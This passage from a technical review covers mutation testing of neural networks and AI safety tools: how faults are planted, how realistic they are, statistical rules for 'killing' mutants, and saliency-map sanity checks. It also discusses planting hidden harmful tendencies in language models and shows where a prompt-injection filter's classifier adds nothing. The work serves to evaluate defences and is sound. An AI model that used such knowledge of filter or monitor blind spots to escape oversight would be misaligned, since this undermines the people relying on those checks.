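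They trained each version five times. A test input kills one run of a mutant if the repaired model classifies the input correctly and the mutant does not. Let *M*(*t*) be the proportion of the mutant's runs that input *t* kills, and let *F*(*t*) be the same proportion for the model with the real fault. Two measures compare them, each summed over all test inputs:

coupling strength = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) ÷ Σ *M*(*t*)

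overlap = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) ÷ Σ max(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*))

Coupling strength measures what share of the inputs that detect the mutant also detect the real fault. Overlap also accounts for inputs that detect the fault but miss the mutant. An invented example with three inputs shows the difference.

| Test input | *M*(*t*) | *F*(*t*) | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
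| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The coupling strength is 0.8 ÷ 1.0 = 0.8, and the overlap is 0.8 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.44. A very mild mutant can have perfect coupling but almost no overlap, because the few inputs that detect it may all detect the real fault but be only a small part of the inputs that do.

Faults planted before training were closer to the real ones on both measures. The last two columns below count the real faults for which DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median score, compared with DeepMutation++ at its default setting and at a range of stronger settings.

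| Dataset | Origin of the faults | Number of faults | DeepCrime highest on coupling | DeepCrime highest on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | Training data | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | Training program | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | Training program | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | Training program | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| All | | 86 | 56 | 64 |

Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in DeepCrime's favour, so the table somewhat overstates its advantage. Their significance tests do not depend on how ties were counted and also favoured DeepCrime on both measures (*p* < 0.001).

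Even the better mutants only roughly imitated real faults. Most of DeepCrime's operators had a median coupling strength above 0.5, but the best reached only about 0.6. Their median overlaps ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. For DeepMutation++, the best operator had a median coupling strength of about 0.5, and every median overlap was below 0.2. Operators that edited weights or neurons did better than those that removed, added or duplicated whole layers.

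The overlap may be low partly because DeepCrime plants one fault at a time, whereas many of the real faults combine several. In a later paper, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski report that 54 of the 67 program faults in this collection include at least one type that a group of eleven DeepCrime operators imitates. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about kinds of fault that nobody has catalogued, for which DeepCrime's advantage may be smaller.

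Both approaches did worse on faults in the training data than on faults in the training program. In CleanML, whose data contain missing values, duplicates and similar defects, no mutant came close to reproducing the effect of a real fault. This weakness matters for safety tools because a model can learn harmful behaviour from its training data even when the code has no errors.

### What realism costs

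DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants for each real fault. At five training runs per mutant, that is 765 runs, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Editing a trained model takes far less computation, though published estimates of the difference vary.

*MuFF* (2025) presents a tool that generates mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime by weakening weights or neurons in a trained network. The often-quoted figure of 150 times comes from a single comparison by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues (2024) on a small network that reads handwritten digits, where the whole analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. Neither ratio can be assumed to hold for a language model.

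Mutants that are faster to produce may still be just as useful for some purposes. The MuFF paper reports that its mutants are on average 25 percentage points more sensitive than DeepCrime's to differences in test set quality, although the realism study describes them as slightly less sensitive. But a mutant can be sensitive to test quality without behaving like any real fault, and the study of the 86 faults did not include MuFF.

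Running the tests can take a lot of computing time even when making the mutants takes little. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, describe an experiment in which nearly 5,000 mutants of three networks were each run on 10,000 test inputs. The 50 million executions took about three weeks on a powerful server.

For agents, almost all the cost comes from running the tests. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. With 50 scenarios, checking one changed agent takes 5,000 runs. If each run costs $5 to $15, as Bhardwaj assumes for complex tasks on leading models, the check costs $25,000 to $75,000. Testing one mutant from each of the twelve operators would cost $300,000 to $900,000. Simple agents cost much less to test. Bhardwaj's own experiments used 7,605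 trials and cost $227, or about three cents a trial.

Bhardwaj suggests using only the most effective operators and stopping the trials for each mutant as soon as the result is clear. Keeping 30% of the operators and halving the number of trials per mutant would leave 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the original trials. However, most of that reduction comes from leaving out 70% of the operators, so the tests would miss some kinds of fault.

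Researchers who test auditing tools on language models usually plant a behaviour by training an existing model a little further, which takes less compute than training one from scratch. None of the realism studies described here measured mutants made this way.

### Does the idea of a mutant still make sense?

Panichella and Liem doubt that mutation testing can be transferred to neural networks without clearer concepts. They regard training data as tests and the training algorithm as the programmer, so only mutation operators that edit a trained network clearly mutate the program. But these edits are often unrealistic, because a training algorithm does not duplicate a layer or replace an activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output) between one step and the next.

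Part of this difficulty disappears when mutation testing evaluates a safety tool instead of a test suite, because changing the training data is then just a way to produce a faulty program. The tester still has to specify exactly what the tool inspects.

Their other objections are harder to answer. One is that mutation testing assumes faults are small, but nobody has defined a small change to a network. Retraining on the same data can change many weights without introducing a fault, and adding noise to a few pixels may have no visible effect. Neurons also differ in importance, so an edit that is trivial in one place may be disastrous in another.

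Later researchers have avoided this problem by measuring a mutant's behaviour instead of the size of the edit. Ahmed and Makedonski score each mutant on realism, which is the overlap defined above, and on resistance, which is how hard the mutant is to kill:

resistance = (1 − *S*)(1 − *G*)

Here *S* is the average probability that a test input kills the mutant, and *G* measures how easily the inputs that kill this mutant kill mutants in general. A mutant is resistant if few inputs kill it and those inputs kill few other mutants. The formula defines "small" in a usable way, although the score depends on the test inputs and on the other mutants in the collection.

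Panichella and Liem also question the two assumptions behind classical mutation testing. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a program is already close to correct, but it is unclear what "close to correct" means for a network. A perfect score on the training data usually shows that the network has memorised its examples, and a high score on new data does not prove that it behaves as people intend. The worst mistakes in preparing data may not be small either, such as collecting a biased dataset in which every individual example may look normal.

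The realism studies do not settle this question, because they rely on labelled data. An input counts as killing a mutant only if the mutant gives the wrong label. Ahmed and colleagues found that this criterion can fail even for simple classifiers, because the repaired model and nearly all its mutants sometimes classified every input correctly. A language model with a hidden harmful tendency might likewise answer ordinary questions as well as one without it. To measure coupling for such faults, researchers would need to compare something other than accuracy.

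As for the coupling effect, the 86 faults support it only partly, with median coupling strengths of about 0.6 at best. For agents, Bhardwaj proves a lower limit on the chance that a test suite with mutation score *τ* detects a real deterioration:

probability of detection ≥ *τ*(1 − *e*^(−*δ*/*δ*₀)).

In this formula, *δ* is the size of the deterioration and *δ*₀ is a scale set by the average effect of a single mutation. With a mutation score of 0.9 and *δ* equal to *δ*₀, the limit is 0.9 × 0.632 ≈ 0.57. But the theorem assumes the coupling effect, so it is not evidence that the effect exists.

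### Learning mutations and selecting them

Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the computation needed to make mutants without making them less realistic. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) trained a neural network to predict how a fault would have changed a classifier's weights. The training data were 19,161 pairs, each consisting of a small classifier and a DeepCrime mutant of it. Given a new classifier and a requested fault, such as a lower learning rate, the network predicts the change to each weight. TensorMutation adds these changes to the existing weights, which produces a mutant without retraining the classifier.

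The researchers compared these mutants with 12 real faults. As a control, they changed the weights by the same total amount in random directions.

| Method | When it plants the fault | Median overlap with the real faults |
|---|---|---|
| TensorMutation | After training | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | Before training | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size | After training | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | After training | 0.058 |

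TensorMutation was significantly better than DeepMutation++ after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.018). Its leads over DeepCrime and the random changes were not significant, but 12 faults are too few to show that the methods are equally good. Still, the result for the random changes suggests that much of a mutant's apparent resemblance to a real fault may come from causing about as much damage, whatever the cause of that damage.

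The same experiments show that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its severity. TensorMutation's weight changes were typically about two-thirds as large as those in the DeepCrime mutants it imitated, yet its mutants typically caused about 1.4 times as many errors. The method has worked only on simple classifiers. Ahmed and colleagues left out three networks with 6.9 to 12.7 million connections because they needed too much memory and time, and large language models have billions of connections.

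The other approach is to keep DeepCrime but run fewer of its operators and settings. Ahmed and Makedonski used three of the four fault datasets to select groups of settings, keeping a group if at least a quarter of its mutants had above-median resistance and realism. They then tried the selection on the fourth dataset, defect4ML. The number of mutants fell by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, while median resistance and realism hardly changed.

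That is a useful saving, but a random sample of the same size would also have left the medians about the same. The share of mutants that were both resistant and realistic is a better measure of the method, and it rose only from 22.1% to 26.6%. Resistance and realism were largely independent, so selecting mutants for one does not reliably improve the other.

### Deciding which faults to plant

A tester should begin with the failures that the safety tool is supposed to catch, because the choice of fault can change how effective the tests appear. Kahani and Bagherzadeh planted 1,084 faults in ten multi-agent systems and compared several ways of choosing tests. The best of three suites meant to represent common practice detected 72% of the faults that changed which agents or tools the system used, but only 56% of those that led an agent to make a forbidden tool call. Reporting only the first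 figure would overstate how well the suite detects faults that lead to unauthorised actions.

The details of an operator also matter. The three suites detected the removal of a tool restriction least often, at 19% to 28%. In this experiment, however, removing the restriction did not make the tool available to the agent, so the agent still could not call it. A different operator made the forbidden tool available, and the suites detected 49% to 62% of its mutants. This second operator better tests whether a suite would detect a security failure.

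The tester must then decide how severe the faults should be. Ma and colleagues discarded mutants that misclassified more than 20% of the test inputs, and DeepCrime also avoids faults that are too easy to detect. Mild faults help find gaps in a set of tests, but they may be poor substitutes for real faults. In the TensorMutation study, four of the real faults in defect4ML caused roughly 4 to 120 times as many errors as DeepCrime's mutants. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to notice and report severe faults, which would leave too few mild ones in the benchmarks.

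Planting the same fault at several strengths is safer because the severity of future faults is unknown. For example, a tester could corrupt 1%, 5% and 20% of the training examples and record the lowest percentage at which the safety tool detects the problem. This threshold is more informative than a single mutation score, which may be high only because the faults were obvious.

Finally, the tester should keep some operators secret from the tool's developers, who may otherwise tune it to recognise the particular faults in the test. Holding back a few mutants from every operator is not enough, because tests often kill either all of a group of similar mutants or none of them. At Google, Petrović and colleagues found that if tests killed one mutant of a line of code, they usually killed all the others on that line.

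It is better to hold back whole families of operators. Developers might work with mutants made by mislabelling data, while the tester reserves those made by changing the loss function or editing weights. The TensorMutation study held back entire classifiers but used the same eleven operators for training and testing, so it tested the method on new models but not on new kinds of fault. A safety tool that detects most of the developers' mutants but few from the reserved families has probably learned to recognise the operators used in development.

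## Deciding whether a difference counts and what an undetected fault means

A test kills a mutant when the mutant's result differs from the original's, but this rule is reliable only if the original always gives the same result. Training the same neural network twice can give different results, because each run usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. A language model used as a judge can also give the same text different scores on different runs.

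DeepMutation, the 2018 tool, counted a mutant as killed if it misclassified even one test input. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, pointed out that retraining the original network would often produce the same kind of "kill" with no fault present. A fall in accuracy over the whole test set is no better as a criterion, because accuracy also fluctuates when only the random choices in training change.

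Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, trained the same digit-reading network 200 times. Accuracy on 10,000 test images averaged 99.15%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, or six images. If these accuracies follow a bell curve, two of the trained networks will get the same number of images right only about one time in twenty. A tester who counted any difference in accuracy as a kill would therefore kill nearly every harmless mutant, and one who counted only falls would kill about half.

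### Setting a tolerance from repeated runs

A simple remedy is to measure the noise before planting any fault. The tester runs the tool repeatedly on identical inputs, records how much the results vary, and ignores differences that noise alone would often produce. The *ε* in SANE's toxicity test is a tolerance of this kind.

Suppose a judge marks answers out of 10, and its marks for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two such marks has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42. Noise alone will produce a fall of more than 1.645 × 0.42 ≈ 0.7 about 5% of the time, so 0.7 is a reasonable tolerance for a single pair of marks. If the tester averages nine marks for each answer, the tolerance shrinks by a factor of √9 = 3, to about 0.23, and the test can detect smaller faults.

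The repeated runs must include every kind of randomness that separates the original from the mutant. Marking one answer many times is enough if the mutant is an edited answer. If the mutant is a retrained model, the tester also has to retrain the clean model several times. Otherwise, a judge that always gives the same text the same mark would appear to need no tolerance, even though two clean copies of the model would write different answers and get different marks.

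### The statistical rule used with DeepCrime

Jahangirova and Tonella proposed comparing groups of networks instead of single ones, and Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, adopted the idea. They train the original 20 times and the mutant 20 times, and measure the accuracy of all 40 networks on the same test set. The test set kills the mutant only if the difference meets two conditions:

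- *p* < 0.05, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect.
- *d* ≥ 0.5, where *d* is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation of the accuracies within each group.

Under this rule, a mutant is a group of networks that share one planted fault. *MuFF* applies the same rule to faults planted after training.

The second condition is meant to exclude trivial differences, but it measures size relative to noise, so a tiny difference can pass when noise is low. For the digit network, *d* = 0.5 corresponds to 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000. The condition also starts to exclude mutants only above about 30 runs of each version. With 20 runs, a difference must already reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant. A tester who cares about practical importance should set a minimum difference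 in meaningful units, such as percentage points or marks.

A single verdict for each mutant also doesn't show which inputs detected it. Ahmed and colleagues kept that information by calculating a killing probability for each test input, but five training runs give only a rough estimate of that probability. If an input kills a mutant in three of the five runs, Humbatova and colleagues' method gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.86.

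### A Bayesian alternative

Tambon and colleagues tested how consistent DeepCrime's rule is. Besides the 200 clean digit networks, they trained 200 networks for each of five mutants, made by deleting part of the training data. They repeatedly drew 20 clean networks and 20 mutant ones at random and recorded how often the rule reported a kill. As a control, they also drew both groups from the clean networks.

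| Training data deleted | Share of comparisons that ended in a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% is close to what a test at the 5% level should produce, although Tambon and colleagues present it as a sign that the rule is unreliable. Mutants with intermediate faults are a bigger problem. With 9.29% of the data deleted, two testers who each trained their own networks would reach opposite verdicts about half the time (2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50). On the networks that DeepCrime's developers published, the rule killed the mutant missing 9.29% of its data but not the one missing 12.38%.

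Tambon and colleagues propose estimating the probability of a kill, *π*, instead of giving a single verdict. They begin by treating every value of *π* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then make *N* comparisons on random draws of networks. If *k* of these end in a kill, Bayes' rule gives

*π* ~ Beta(*k* + 1, *N* − *k* + 1), with mean (*k* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2).

With 45 kills in 100 comparisons, the mean is 46/102 ≈ 0.45. All the draws come from the same limited collection of networks, so Tambon and colleagues repeat the calculation on 100 random resamples of that collection and average the resulting distributions.

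To reach a verdict, they compare the averaged distribution with two ideal cases, one in which every comparison ends in a kill and one in which none does:

*R* = distance from "never killed" ÷ distance from "always killed".

A ratio above 1 favours a kill. Comparing clean networks with each other gave ratios of at most 0.82, so Tambon and colleagues treat a ratio below 0.82 as very strong evidence against a kill and a ratio above 1.22 (roughly 1 ÷ 0.82) as very strong evidence for one. Values near 1 support neither verdict, so the method has three outcomes: likely killed, likely not killed, and undecided.

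They suggest a ratio of 1.15 as a cautious threshold for a kill. Of the five mutants in the table, only the one missing 30.93% of its data meets this threshold. The mutant missing 18.57% has a ratio of 1.05, barely above the 1.00 of the two mutants before it, but the original rule kills it 85% of the time and kills each of those two less than half the time. The estimated probability is more informative than the ratio, so a tester should report it.

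Even that probability depends on the number of networks in each group. With many more networks, DeepCrime's rule would give consistent results for almost any mutant, killing it if the true value of *d* was above 0.5 and not killing it otherwise. Much of the inconsistency that Tambon and colleagues found therefore comes from having too few runs.

Tambon and colleagues found that the sampling error was relatively small with 190 networks per mutant, and that it was largest for faults of intermediate size, where a tester most needs precision. Training that many networks takes a lot of compute. At DeepCrime's median of 153 mutants per real fault, 200 runs of each mutant would mean 30,600 training runs.

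### What five runs can show

In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), Jahan, Rajput and colleagues used far fewer runs per mutant. They planted 4,096 faults in seven small transformers (the type of network behind most large language models) to train a tool that diagnoses such faults. Each fault affected one component. For example, one operator reversed the mask that controls which words the model may use.

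The study trained each clean model and each mutant with the same five random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. This gave five pairs of runs, each with one clean model and one mutant. The study then used a one-sided sign-flip test to compare accuracy on classification tasks, or prediction error on text for language models.

Suppose the fault lowers accuracy by 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 percentage points in the five pairs, 2.6 in total. If the fault had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be a fall or a rise, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The *p*-value is the share of these patterns with a total fall of at least 2.6. Only the observed pattern qualifies, so *p* = 1/32 ≈ 0.031, and the test kills the mutant.

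Suppose instead that accuracy rises by 0.1 in the last pair. The total fall is then 2.4, and two of the 32 patterns reach it: the observed one and the one with five falls. The *p*-value is 2/32 ≈ 0.063, so the mutant survives, even though accuracy fell by an average of 0.48 points. The *p*-value cannot lie between 1/32 and 2/32, so at the 0.05 level the test kills a mutant only if all five differences point in the expected direction. A single tie lets the mutant survive. However, five falls of 0.01 points would kill it, because this rule sets no minimum effect size.

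A harmless mutant that differs from the clean model only by chance has a 1/32 probability of producing five falls, so a tester should expect 100/32 ≈ 3.1 false kills among 100 such mutants. If the results are independent, the probability of at least one false kill is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%. Jahan and colleagues also apply their test to pairs of clean runs with different seeds, which directly estimates the rate of false kills.

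False kills probably had little effect on the data. The test killed 1,598 of 1,955 mutants of the classification models and 1,180 of 2,141 mutants of the language generators, leaving 1,318 survivors. Even if every survivor were harmless, the expected number of false kills would be 1,318/31 ≈ 43, or about 1.5% of the 2,778 kills.

Missed faults matter more in the study by Jahan and colleagues, who discarded all the surviving mutants because they could not be sure that those faults had any effect. They acknowledge that their test may miss weak or noisy mutants. Discarding the survivors keeps the labels in the training data reliable. But their diagnostic tool is meant for faults that developers overlook because training appears normal, and the selection kept only faults that worsened performance in all five runs. The tool detected 85% to 91% of the planted faults in model and task combinations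 that were not in its training data. It detected 8 of 11 real faults from public software projects and identified the correct cause of 4. Eleven cases are too few to show whether the selection made the planted faults easier to detect.

Small changes in the number of runs greatly affect this test. With four pairs, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/16, so the test cannot kill a mutant at the 0.05 level. With six, the three most extreme of the 64 patterns have *p*-values below 0.05, so the test can kill a mutant despite one contrary result if that result is among the two smallest differences. To keep the chance of any false kill among 100 mutants below 5%, a tester could require *p* < 0.05/100 for each mutant, which takes at least 11 pairs.

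### When replacing a component makes little difference

In ordinary software, a surviving mutant that is not equivalent points to a gap in the tests. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) describe other possibilities in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*. They examined whether a benchmark could show that one component of a safety filter mattered. Their research group had built the filter, BARBICAN, to block prompt injection (text containing hidden instructions meant to take control of an AI agent). Its early stages send doubtful inputs to a classifier, which labels each one malicious or benign. BARBICAN blocks every input labelled malicious, but releases an input labelled benign only if further rules allow it.

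In this test, the benchmark of 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, serves as the test suite. Each mutant is a copy of the filter that uses something else in place of the classifier's verdicts.

| Operator | Replacement for the classifier's verdicts |
|---|---|
| Positive constant | "Malicious" every time |
| Negative constant | "Benign" every time |
| Random | Random verdicts, with "malicious" as likely as in the classifier's own verdicts |
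| Swap | The classifier's own verdicts, shuffled among the inputs |

If the benchmark cannot distinguish the real verdicts from shuffled ones, it provides no evidence that the classifier's judgement is useful.

BARBICAN makes the same decisions whenever its settings and input order are the same, so repeated runs would add no information. The remaining uncertainty is whether a result depends on which prompts are in the benchmark. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore use the exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two versions are equally accurate, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favour either version, so 11 disagreements have 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely patterns.

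| Only the original is right | Only the mutant is right | Exact *p*-value | Verdict at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 2 × (55 + 11 + 1)/2,048 ≈ 0.065 | Survives |
| 10 | 1 | 2 × (11 + 1)/2,048 ≈ 0.012 | Killed |

The numbers in brackets count the patterns at least as lopsided as the observed one, and the factor of 2 allows for either version being better. The two verdicts differ because of one prompt, no matter how many thousands of prompts both versions handle equally well.

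The test assumes that the prompts are independent, but many in this benchmark were near-copies of each other. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş sorted the prompts into 21,807 groups and repeated their comparisons, treating each group as one unit. The *p*-value for removing a different part of the filter rose from 0.018 to 0.09, so that result was no longer significant.

Only the two constant operators were run on BARBICAN. Labelling everything benign made 140 decisions worse and none better, while labelling everything malicious made 12 better and none worse. The benchmark killed both mutants, but the second did better than the original classifier. A tester should therefore record whether each killed mutant was worse or better than the original.

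The rest of the filter passed 7,453 inputs to the classifier, 96.8% of them malicious. A benign verdict could release only 152 of these inputs, all malicious, so no classifier in that position could do better than always answering "malicious". Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş confirmed this by fixing a real fault in how the classifier's input was split into pieces. The repair increased how often the classifier rated a malicious input above a benign one from 39%, which is worse than guessing, to 86%. Yet it made 48 of the filter's decisions worse and only 7 better.

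Switching the classifier off would have given a confusing picture of its importance. Doing so changed 674 decisions if the filter treated the affected inputs as allowed, 135 if it left them unresolved, and 12 if it used its built-in fallback. Most of the 674 changes came from how the filter handled those inputs, not from the classifier's judgement. Of the 19 published layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed, 16 were tested by removing or isolating components to measure their importance, and none were tested with a constant verdict.

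### Three explanations for a survivor

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş give three reasons why a mutant of this kind might survive:

- The component has almost no opportunity to improve the system's decisions. The mutants then behave differently on a few inputs but are about equally accurate, and the benchmark kills them only by chance. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş call these mutants accuracy-equivalent.
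- The component is no better than chance on the inputs it receives, so random verdicts do just as well.
- The benchmark is too weak. This explanation is justified only if the component can affect many correct decisions and is good at telling its inputs apart.

They investigated these explanations with a second filter, simulated from publicly available classifiers. Its final classifier received a balanced mix of inputs (48% malicious), and a benign verdict from it could release 2,009 of them. The benchmark killed all 200 random mutants and all 200 swap mutants. Of the 2,009 inputs, 1,231 were benign and 778 malicious, so always answering "benign" would be correct 1,231 times. A perfect classifier would make 778 more correct decisions than that, and this one made 519 more.

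On a separate set of 2,003 prompts, the tests killed only 9 of the 200 random mutants (4.5%) and 5 of the 200 swap mutants (2.5%), about what chance would produce if the mutants were as good as the original. The original classifier was almost useless on this set because it rated malicious inputs above benign ones only 56% of the time, compared with 91% on the main benchmark. But only 406 prompts reached the classifier, so the tests could also have missed a small real advantage of the original over the mutants.

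Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then varied which inputs the simulated filter sent to its classifier, 3,000 at a time. Whenever most of the random mutants survived, either a benign verdict could release fewer than 100 benign inputs or the classifier separated the two kinds of input poorly, so a weak benchmark was never needed to explain the survivors. This result comes from one simulated filter and may not hold elsewhere.

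A change elsewhere in the system can also let a previously detectable fault survive testing. In earlier versions of BARBICAN, a benign verdict could release 3,309 benign inputs. That number fell to zero after the developers removed benchmark prompts from the filter's store of known patterns, and the fault in the classifier's input no longer showed in the filter's overall accuracy.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş designed an automatic check for this problem that compares the classifier with constant and random verdicts whenever the software changes. They tried it on 42 arrangements of the simulated filter, alongside a comparison of overall accuracy and a direct test of the classifier.

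| Planted fault | New check | Overall accuracy | Direct test of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign verdicts can no longer release anything | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| The classifier's scores are reversed | 31 | 31 | 36 |

The direct test was the best way to find reversed scores, but it could not detect the blocked verdicts because the classifier had not changed. A safety tool that is part of a larger system therefore needs tests both on its own and within that system.

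### Which survivors count against the tests

The mutation score leaves out equivalent mutants, so the tester has to decide which survivors to exclude. Humbatova and colleagues use the training data as a reference, because a network should be most sensitive to changes in the examples it learned from. Their score for a mutation operator is

mutation score = settings that both the test set and the training data kill ÷ settings that the training data kill.

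Suppose the operator can delete up to 99% of the training examples. If the training data detect any deletion above 5%, but the test set detects only those above 25%, the score is (0.99 − 0.25)/(0.99 − 0.05) ≈ 0.79.

This avoids having to prove that a mutant is equivalent, but it can exclude real faults. A model with a harmful tendency that appears only in unusual situations might perform normally on all its training examples, and the formula would then count the fault as impossible to kill. A kill witness, meaning one valid input on which the mutant demonstrably fails, is enough to show that the mutant belongs in the score.

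Accuracy-equivalent mutants need separate treatment because they behave differently from the original, and a test that compared individual decisions could kill them. The tester can reasonably leave them out of a score that measures whether a benchmark can detect changes in accuracy, but should still report how many there were, since a large number suggests that the component has little influence on the system's accuracy.

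Other surviving mutants remain undecided, because a *p*-value above 0.05 does not show that a fault is harmless. A confidence interval can help decide these cases. With 20 runs of the digit network and 20 of a mutant with similar variation, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is the observed difference plus or minus about 0.04 percentage points. If the observed drop is 0.02 points, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a rise of 0.02 to a drop of 0.06. A tester who decided in advance that only drops of at least 0.1 points matter can exclude this mutant as harmless. If a drop of 0.05 points would matter, the tester needs more runs.

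## Testing tools that explain what a model has learned

Researchers usually display an attribution method's scores for an image as a saliency map, which highlights the most influential pixels. If the map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea. They fit the definition of mutation tests, although the researchers did not use that term. The damaged network is the mutant, and a saliency method kills it if the map changes.

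### Randomising weights and labels

The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues started with the layers nearest the output and worked back towards the input, comparing the new saliency map with the original after each step. Their largest network, the photograph classifier Inception v3, took 17 steps to randomise completely. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others alone. This shows which layers a map depends on.

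The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it gives the shuffled label for over 95% of those images. The labels now have nothing to do with the images, so the network can only memorise them and does no better than guessing on new images. If the maps for this network look like those for a properly trained one, they cannot be explaining a learned connection between images and labels.

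A model with two inputs shows why the explanation should change:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The gradient of *f* measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Here it is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights give a new explanation. Another attribution method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input *x* with a baseline *x̄*, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies the average by the difference:

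score of input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) × average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ between *x̄* and *x*

With a baseline of zero, the two-input model's scores are (*w*₁*x*₁, *w*₂*x*₂). Suppose the input is (10, 0.1) and the tester replaces the trained weights with random ones.

| | Trained weights (3, −1) | Random weights (−0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | (30, −0.1) | (−5, 0.2) |

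If the tester ignores the signs, the gradient ranks the first input higher in the trained model and the second input higher in the random one, while Integrated Gradients ranks the first input higher in both models because that input is 100 times larger. If the tester keeps the signs, the Integrated Gradients ranking reverses between the two models.

Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks.

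| Method | How it produces the map | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of a small change in each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of important regions | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map | Failed |
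| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies an average gradient by the input's difference from a baseline | Depended on the comparison |

The Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps hardly changed, however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by unsigned score stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the original and new rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

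Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced this to the multiplication by the input, which does not depend on the model. Without it, the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomisation was almost half as high. In a language model that classifies sentiment, the explanations after randomisation were almost unrelated to the original ones, with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word by many numbers, and the researchers added up the scores of those numbers to get one score per word, so positive and negative values largely cancelled out.

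The assessment of Integrated Gradients therefore depends on how people will use it. A heat map of unsigned scores doesn't show the signs, so the unsigned comparison is the relevant one for someone reading it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing explanations with and without the multiplier to see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

A saliency map's plausible appearance is poor evidence that it explains the model. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. The maps looked much like that output, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Someone who expects a classifier to rely on the bird in a photo will find an outline of the bird convincing, even if an edge detector produced it.

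### When an unchanged map may be correct

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a map can stay the same for a legitimate reason. MNIST, one of the datasets in the original tests, consists of handwritten digits on an empty background. A trained network relies on the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it too because the picture contains nothing else. The correct maps for the two networks might then be similar. In mutation-testing terms, which Yona and Greenfeld do not use, the untrained network could be an equivalent mutant for the saliency map.

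They describe the problem as confounding. The choice of task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, so a similarity between maps may come from the task and not from the saliency method. To remove this effect, they average over several tasks:

Λ(*x*) = Σₜ [*S*(*x*; *M*ₜ) − *S*(*x*; *M*′)] × Pr(*t* | *x*)

Here *S*(*x*; *M*) is the map for image *x* and network *M*. *M*ₜ is a network trained on task *t*, *M*′ is an untrained network, and Pr(*t* | *x*) is the probability of the task given the image. If Λ(*x*) is not zero, the choice of model affects the map.

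Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the correct map for an untrained one. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In the second, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some images of digits, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The third used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label.

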